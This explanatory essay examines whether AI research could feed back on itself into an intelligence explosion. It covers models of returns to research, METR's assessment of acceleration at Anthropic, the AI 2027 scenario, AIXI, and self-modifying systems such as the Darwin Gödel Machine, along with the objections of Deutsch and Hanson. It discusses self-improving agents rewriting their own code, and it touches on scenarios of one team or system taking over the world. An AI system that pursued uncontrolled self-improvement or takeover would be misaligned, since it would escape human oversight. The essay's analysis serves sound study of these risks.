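Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares steady doubling with a model of Nick Bostrom's in which intelligence grows faster the higher it gets. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, intelligence passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

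To see whether AI could speed up its own progress, we can imagine that the number of chips and the number of human researchers both stop growing. If AI progress still speeds up, the feedback loop sustains itself. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, because only better software is driving it.

### The feedback loop with fixed hardware

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a given set of chips can do with it. Suppose AI does all AI research. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so the research done each month is proportional to A.

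Research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. The returns to software research, r, measure how much harder. If cumulative research input doubles, A doubles r times. Writing C for cumulative research input and k for a constant that sets the units, the loop is:

A = C^r

dC/dt = kA

Combining the two gives the growth rate of software:

(dA/dt)/A = rk · A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as A rises. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.

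The same result follows from counting doublings. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research, and dividing by two gives 0.89 of the time. With r = 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much research and therefore 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

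| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000x) | Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years | 82 years |

With r = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them take only about nine times as long as the first. In the equation, A therefore becomes infinite after a little over four and a half years.

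Progress can't physically become infinite. A fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations a second, and for any task there is some best possible program. As software approaches that limit, further research yields smaller and smaller improvements, and r falls towards zero. The doublings would also have to become shorter than the time it takes to run a single test. Thorstad mentions a famous 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population grew very fast for a while, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off. An infinity in the equation means that growth would keep accelerating until something left out of the equation stopped it, and the equation can't be used to predict when that would happen.

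An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Once AI can do all of the research, the research workforce could quickly grow enormously. The first few doublings might then take weeks, even if each one took longer than the last. The burst would fade without outside help, but it could produce several years' worth of ordinary progress.

### Estimating the returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r from historical data. They compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast research effort had grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. If efficiency quadruples while research input doubles, for example, r is 2. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above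 1. They also expect that, soon after AI can do all of the research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives Eth and Davidson's range as 1 to 4 and collects other estimates. Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, Davidson and Houlden used computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill used computer vision and language models. The last column below shows the change in doubling time that each central estimate implies under the simple model.

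| Estimate | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

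Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. A value just above 1 also speeds up progress only gradually. At 1.07, each doubling is about 4 percent shorter than the last, and ten doublings take 82 percent as long as they would at a constant pace, so for years an observer could hardly tell the explosion from an ordinary trend.

Thorstad thinks diminishing returns make a long acceleration very unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one by the 2000s. He also cites Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts on computer chips about every two years, which took eighteen times as much research effort to sustain in 2014 as in 1971.

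The model already includes diminishing returns, so the outcome depends on how severe they are. The chip figures support the case for an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5. If returns to AI software were anywhere near as good, the loop would easily sustain itself.

Thorstad is more convincing when he says that an explosion needs high returns to last. An estimate of r describes only the period of progress it is based on, and some of AI's past gains were available only once. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data, and discovering that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. None of the estimates shows whether r would stay above 1 for five more doublings before collapsing, which would make software 32 times as efficient, or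 for twenty, which would make it about a million times as efficient.

### When AI can do only part of the research

The simple model begins with AI doing all of the research. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that, when people and AI share the work and AI takes over more of it. It has two measures of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing on the tasks it can do.

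Tadepalli separates them because a large number of weak researchers can't always replace a strong one. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and no number of first-year computer science students would have done his job better, though in the simple model a large enough number would.

An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the work still has to wait for people to finish theirs. Thorstad makes a similar point about algorithms. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the algorithm is only ten times faster. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers does not grow.

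Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, he combines the yearly fall in the computation models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with three estimates based on training, and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates is 1.07.

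For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task up to its horizon and none beyond it. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. He counts only 46 percent of the growth in horizons, because the rest came from more training compute, which the model holds fixed. This gives a return of 3.45.

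Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7 percent, only efficiency improved fast enough, and in the remaining 7 percent both were too slow. Efficiency mattered most. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest progress had one.

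Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The figure of 3.45 may also overstate how far capability is above the threshold. His method treats METR's software tasks as a fair sample of AI research, but horizons on real work inside AI companies seem to be much shorter than on METR's tests. He also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models. Both needs could hold back an explosion, so including them would lower the 49 percent.

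### Experiments and training runs

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. The historical estimates of r may not reflect this problem, because researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. Some of the progress that Eth and Davidson compare with the number of researchers may have come from the extra chips.

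For example, suppose labour and experiments are equally important, so that research output is the square root of their product. If experiments are held fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises output by only 41 percent, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress would slow down instead of exploding as it does in the first table.

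Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms make experiments cheaper too. A laboratory that needs half as much computation to train a model of a given quality can run twice as many tests on the same chips. If experiments got cheaper as fast as AI labour did, the threshold would go back to 1. This seems most plausible for small tests. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and checking for that will keep taking a lot of computing power as long as the largest models use most of a company's chips. Tadepalli reports that estimates of how well labour can substitute for computing power range from not at all to fairly easily, so the evidence doesn't settle how high the threshold is.

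Training time is a separate obstacle, since a new model can take months to train regardless of how many researchers there are. In the example with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the doubling time falls to three months after six doublings, when software is 64 times as efficient. If a training run took three months and could not be shortened, the loop would then be hard to speed up much further unless each run delivered more than one doubling.

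Developers could avoid some of this delay. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs. But a company has to divide each efficiency gain between finishing sooner and training a stronger model. Other improvements, such as better reinforcement learning on an existing model or better software tools around it, don't require a new pretraining run. Eth and Davidson conclude that both obstacles would slow an explosion but might not prevent it.

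These limits also affect how far an explosion would go. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* puts the chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 percent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten at about 20 percent. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including progress from new chips. Thorstad would probably expect less. He cites evidence from chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If ability also grows only linearly as A grows exponentially, a thousandfold rise in A could be a fairly ordinary amount of progress.

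### What METR found at Anthropic

The estimates so far come from years when people did nearly all of the research. In 2026 METR studied Anthropic, where AI was doing a good deal of it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

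METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

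This estimate is sensitive to how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions.

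METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. By a simple calculation, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first jump in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic started using large-scale reinforcement learning around then.

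The public can't check the 80 percent figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the question that matters most for the feedback loop. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

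Some evidence from outside the assessment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each adding eight times as much code a day as before, and called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argued in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, even this figure implies that AI coding tools more than double what a researcher gets done.

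Anthropic's progress could continue steadily at twice the old pace for years, just as it did at the old one. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and comparing two periods can't show whether it will. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

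The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

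### From twice the pace to superintelligence within a year

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Although she works at METR, she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has four steps:

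1. Training compute and better algorithms both contribute to AI progress, and compute did not speed up. The algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments have not sped up, labour has to grow by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the higher pace, keeping it up takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.
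4. If AI keeps improving, it will speed up researchers even more, which will improve AI even faster.

A tenfold gain in labour here means that each Anthropic researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. Their reports offer some support, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the same bias could still inflate the staff's figure.

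Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automated research. In his extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

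Cotra's date depends on METR's central estimates of both the doubling and AI's share of it, and the second step magnifies any error in them. Squaring alone turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into a range of 1.7 to 9 for labour. At the low end, an Anthropic researcher would get 1.7 times as much done, which is like having a very good assistant and far from living in a time warp.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which the second and third make harder to achieve. If labour has to rise fourfold to double the pace of algorithmic progress, it has to rise sixteenfold to quadruple it, and then keep rising as ideas get harder to find. AI might supply that much labour, since copies of a model are cheap and each new model is better than the last. But the compounding that Cotra describes requires AI's contribution to grow faster than the amount needed to hold the pace steady, which is the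 condition that r describes. A doubling that has already happened doesn't guarantee this.

Ramez Naam thinks AI falls well short of that condition. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that maintaining the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. Cotra's third step is similar to this last point, but she draws the opposite conclusion about what comes next.

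Naam's estimate is far more pessimistic than most estimates of r, which put the loop near the threshold. Part of the difference may be that he bases his figure on today's loop, in which people still do much of the research, while the simple model assumes that AI does all of it. He also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration. METR's November report weakened that argument but didn't refute it, since a doubling is an acceleration but not yet a runaway one. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

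### The chain of events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes this loop in a fictional timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. In it, a company called OpenBrain prioritizes building AI that is good at AI research. In early 2026 its models make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. By January 2027 a better model has tripled the pace.

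In March 2027 OpenBrain has a model that codes better than the best human programmers, and it runs 200,000 copies. This only quadruples the original pace of algorithmic progress, because the copies still have to wait for experiments and lack good judgment about which ones to run. The next model, in September, has that judgment. OpenBrain then makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

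Growing data centres and existing methods are enough to produce the first useful AI researchers, without a human breakthrough. Those researchers then help to find some of the abilities that sceptics think are missing, including a better form of memory. This makes it a trend scenario, though one in which AI makes important discoveries.

Even the authors never agreed on the dates. When they published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and some of his colleagues expected later dates. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than its previous model had, mainly because they now expected a smaller speed-up while AI was doing only part of the research. A simplified version of that model, which Kwa described in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, predicted that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. The group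 then adopted earlier dates in early 2026, and Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's findings at Anthropic bear on the assumption behind the December revision. Mowshowitz says that if the pace of overall progress doubles by October 2026, it will be several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Cotra's first step helps explain why, since that doubling corresponds to algorithms improving two to three times as fast, and the scenario doesn't have them improving three times as fast until January 2027. Yet the scenario's projected time horizons were far too high for real work inside AI companies. Both can be true if AI that still needs frequent human direction speeds up research more than *AI 2027* projected. Then the early part of the loop could run ahead of schedule while the later part, in which AI directs the research itself, remains years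 away.

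## What a fundamental theory of intelligence would be, and whether machines must wait for one

Forecasters can estimate r, which measures how strongly AI research feeds back on itself, from records of past progress without knowing what intelligence is or why each improvement worked. In the strict breakthrough scenario, such improvements can't lead to an explosion until someone produces a fundamental theory of intelligence.

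A complete theory would define intelligence in a way that lets us say which of two systems is more intelligent, even if neither is anything like a person. It would explain why some systems are intelligent and others aren't, for example why a human brain can learn chemistry and a chimpanzee's can't. It would also give engineers a design for an intelligent machine that they could build with computers they can afford. The most developed candidate, universal AI, has an exact definition, part of an explanation and no usable design.

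### Universal AI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed universal AI from about 2000, building on work that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Universal AI consists of a prediction method, an agent that acts on the predictions, and a score for comparing agents.

Solomonoff's method predicts how a sequence will continue. Suppose the digits so far are 01010101. Infinitely many rules fit them, including "alternate forever" and "alternate eight times, then print only zeros". Solomonoff considered every computer program whose output begins with the digits seen so far, and gave more weight to shorter programs. The total weight of a sequence x is:

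M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. To find the probability that the next digit is 1, we divide the weight of x followed by 1 by the weight of x. A program that alternates forever is shorter than one that alternates and then stops, so the method predicts that the pattern will continue.

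The method, called Solomonoff induction, learns from very little data. If a K-bit program describes the source of a sequence of zeros and ones, the expected sum of squared errors over an unlimited number of predictions is at most about 0.35 times K, or about 350 for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

Hutter's agent, AIXI, uses the same idea to choose actions. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well it is doing. For each action a that it could take after a history h, AIXI calculates:

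Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [reward in e + max Q(hae, a′)]

The sum runs over every possible response e from the environment, and ξ is the probability of that response according to the weighted mix of environments. The last term is the value of the best next action a′, calculated the same way until the end of the planning period. AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because trying something unfamiliar gets a high Q whenever the knowledge gained is likely to raise later rewards.

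In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defined the intelligence of any agent π as its average success across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI maximises this quantity, so no agent can score higher. Legg and Veness (2011) argued in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that researchers need a precise definition of this sort to measure progress towards general intelligence reliably.

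The definition is exact, but some of its choices are disputable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in decisions across many environments, but criticises Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. This matters less for prediction as data accumulate, but an agent may do irreversible damage before it has enough data. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a badly chosen language, AIXI can expect any departure from some arbitrary routine to bring permanently low reward, so it keeps to the routine and never gets the evidence that would correct the error.

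### Why nobody can build AIXI

Calculating M(x) exactly would require identifying every program that eventually prints x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print it, and others run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell such cases apart. A computer can approximate M(x) by running more programs for longer, but it has no way to determine how close the approximation is. AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score have the same problem.

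Brute-force approximation is hopeless in practice too. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 80,000 years, and each extra bit would double the time. Some approximations need less computation. One from 2011 learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man, and Legg and Veness built a prototype intelligence test based on the score. Neither has led to anything like a modern AI system.

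In DeepMind's 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues judge that modern developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", even though two of them, Hutter and Legg, had good reason to credit the theory with the success of modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately give an engineer a recipe for a combustion engine, and they think developers may build superintelligence before anyone fully connects the theory to practice.

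The leading candidate for a fundamental theory may help to explain why current methods work. Prediction and compression are closely related, because a model that gives the next fragment of text a probability p can be used to store that fragment in −log₂ p bits. A lower pretraining loss therefore means a smaller compressed file. Training a large network to predict a huge variety of text is a very rough approximation of Solomonoff's search for short programs. Genewein and colleagues see this as some support for the trend scenario, in which the present paradigm can go a long way, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

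Universal AI leaves much of intelligence unexplained, however. A brain can't test every program, and universal AI doesn't explain the shortcuts that let it learn anyway. AIXI also doesn't cover self-improvement. It can model only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it can't model a world that contains itself, let alone plan changes to its own program. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension that addresses this, but Jürgen Schmidhuber took a different approach to self-improvement more than twenty years earlier.

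### Improving by proof and improving by test

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the goal.
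2. A second component searches for a possible rewrite together with a proof that making it now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
3. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace the searching component too.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. A proof that making a rewrite now is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best possible one, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

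Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine would also run out of time long before it found many of the proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But engineers usually have no proof for the improvements they make, and adopt most of them because they worked when tried.

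Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool sounds useful for a coding agent but may confuse the particular model using it.

Their system begins with a single coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

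Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of real repair jobs in Python software. They also used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the language model replaced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
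| SWE-bench, with the language model replaced by o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

A score of 50 percent on 200 tasks, the largest sample used during the SWE-bench run, has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The overall gain is much too large to be luck, although some of the individual steps may be. The last four rows show that the changes also helped with other models and tasks, by widely varying amounts. The changes were fairly ordinary. The agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to attempt a task several times and pick the best result.

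Two comparison runs support the design. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so better agents didn't become better modifiers, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. Among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, scores fell twice from parent to child, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage.

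This is a real but narrow case of self-improvement. The language model inside the agent never changed, so the system improved only how it used a model that other people had trained. It couldn't alter its own procedure for choosing and testing agents either. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks is also better at modifying itself, and they don't know whether longer runs would keep producing gains. The best agent performed about as well as the leading hand-designed open-source agent and worse than the best commercial ones.

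Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the results of all its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified.

Schmidhuber's machine can't change anything until someone writes down formal axioms for its environment, and nobody has such axioms for a language model repairing other people's software. The Darwin Gödel Machine needs only a way to score the results. So at least modest self-improvement can begin without a theory of intelligence. But a system that relies on tests improves only at what the tests measure, and good tests are hard to design for the most important parts of AI research.

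### Why Solomonoff and Deutsch expected theory to come first

Solomonoff expected a theory to come before self-improvement. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he set out six future milestones, which run roughly as follows:

1. A very general theory of problem solving.
2. A machine that can work effectively on improving itself.
3. A machine that can read written material and store it in a form useful for solving problems.
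4. A machine with roughly human ability in the fields it was designed for.
5. A machine as capable as the whole community of computer scientists.
6. A machine many times more capable than that community.

Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The theory was supposed to make the first self-improving machine possible, and the acceleration would come later.

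AI has not developed in the order Solomonoff listed. Language models absorb written material and use it to solve problems, and METR estimates that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic considerably, yet nobody has produced a practical general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff's order could still hold for machines that improve themselves without human direction, a stage that AI at Anthropic had not reached when METR studied it. But his list is no longer a reason to think a theory has to come first.

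The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has given a philosophical argument that it does. He set it out in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, "Creative Blocks":

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a thinking brain, so AGI must be possible.
2. What makes people generally intelligent is their ability to create new explanations.
3. New explanations don't come from extrapolating observations. Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, and none on which it began with 20, but he wasn't surprised when the year 2000 arrived. He had an explanation of how calendars work. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people reach explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
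4. Programmers can't specify this ability by listing the right outputs, because anyone who could write down a new explanation in advance would already have it.
5. They therefore need a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, from which they could tell which programs have the ability without running them.

A fundamental theory of intelligence would define intelligence, explain how it works and provide much of the design for an intelligent machine. Deutsch thought AI research had made no progress towards AGI in six decades because it lacked such a theory. He thought a single idea might be all that was missing, since the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are small, but that it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

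The argument is weakest in the move from the fourth step to the fifth. People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have specified. Nobody could have written down the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent beforehand, but a test could identify it. Genewein and colleagues list more striking results from 2026: AI runs helped construct a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Developers trained these systems without a theory of how minds create explanations.

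Deutsch could reply that a computer can check a proof but not a scientific explanation. He also rejects identifying general intelligence by behaviour alone, so no list of achievements would necessarily change his mind. However, an intelligence explosion depends only on what the systems can do. If they can do AI research well enough to speed up their own improvement, it doesn't matter whether they create explanations in Deutsch's sense.

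Deutsch doubts that AGI would lead to minds qualitatively superior to human ones. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that anything able to create explanations can in principle understand whatever there is to understand, so a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory. But a great many machine researchers thinking a thousand times faster than people could still cause an intelligence explosion.

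### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson agrees that a sudden explosion would need a powerful general theory, but he thinks there is probably no such theory. In "The Betterness Explosion", a blog post from June 2011, he imagines someone who discovers a grand unified theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve himself, then to improve the theory. He soon outdoes everyone at business, politics and war, and can take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because we have little reason to think that one theory could explain how to improve jokes, sleep and armies. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word, covering many separate mental abilities that people improve one at a time.

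Hanson gave a historical example in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. As Hanson tells it in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

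Hanson later specified that he doubts a "local" explosion, in which one small team finds a very powerful innovation in AI design, keeps it secret and overtakes the rest of the world within days or months. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson gives fifteen reasons for doubt, including that high-level design had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that brains resemble cities and economies, where a mass of useful detail matters more than the overall plan. In a 2023 interview with Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he added that companies are already more capable than any individual and improve themselves, but slowly. He said that for one system to improve suddenly, someone would have to find a much easier way of doing something very important.

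One reply is that intelligence has a common core in a way that betterness doesn't. Yudkowsky made this case in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers a different critic but applies here too. He compares ways of predicting coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance suits only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, can learn the bias of any coin. But after a long run of alternating heads and tails, it still gives heads about a 50 percent chance, while a person notices the pattern. Solomonoff induction would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. Each method works in more kinds of environment than the one before, so it makes sense to call one more general than another.

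This shows that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but not that there is a useful theory of it to discover, since the most general method on Yudkowsky's list is the one nobody can compute.

Hanson's objection also mostly doesn't apply to the trend scenario, in which an explosion comes from many small improvements. Hanson thinks most progress happens this way. A company running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have its own large community of builders and users. Engelbart's tools sped up only part of his team's work, whereas AI might eventually do all of it. If Hanson is right about how innovation works, a small team with a secret theory is unlikely to make a sudden leap, but a broad acceleration depends on whether the small improvements keep coming fast enough.

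### Steam engines, aircraft, brains and the atomic bomb

People can build something before they understand it, as they did with the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and in the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design by varying one thing at a time on a test engine. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then, engineers had already made engines several times more efficient than Newcomen's.

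Newcomen's engine did depend on a recent scientific discovery, the force of atmospheric pressure, which experimenters had demonstrated in the 1650s. Condensing steam left a partial vacuum in the cylinder, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. So inventors may need some relevant facts even when they can do without a general theory.

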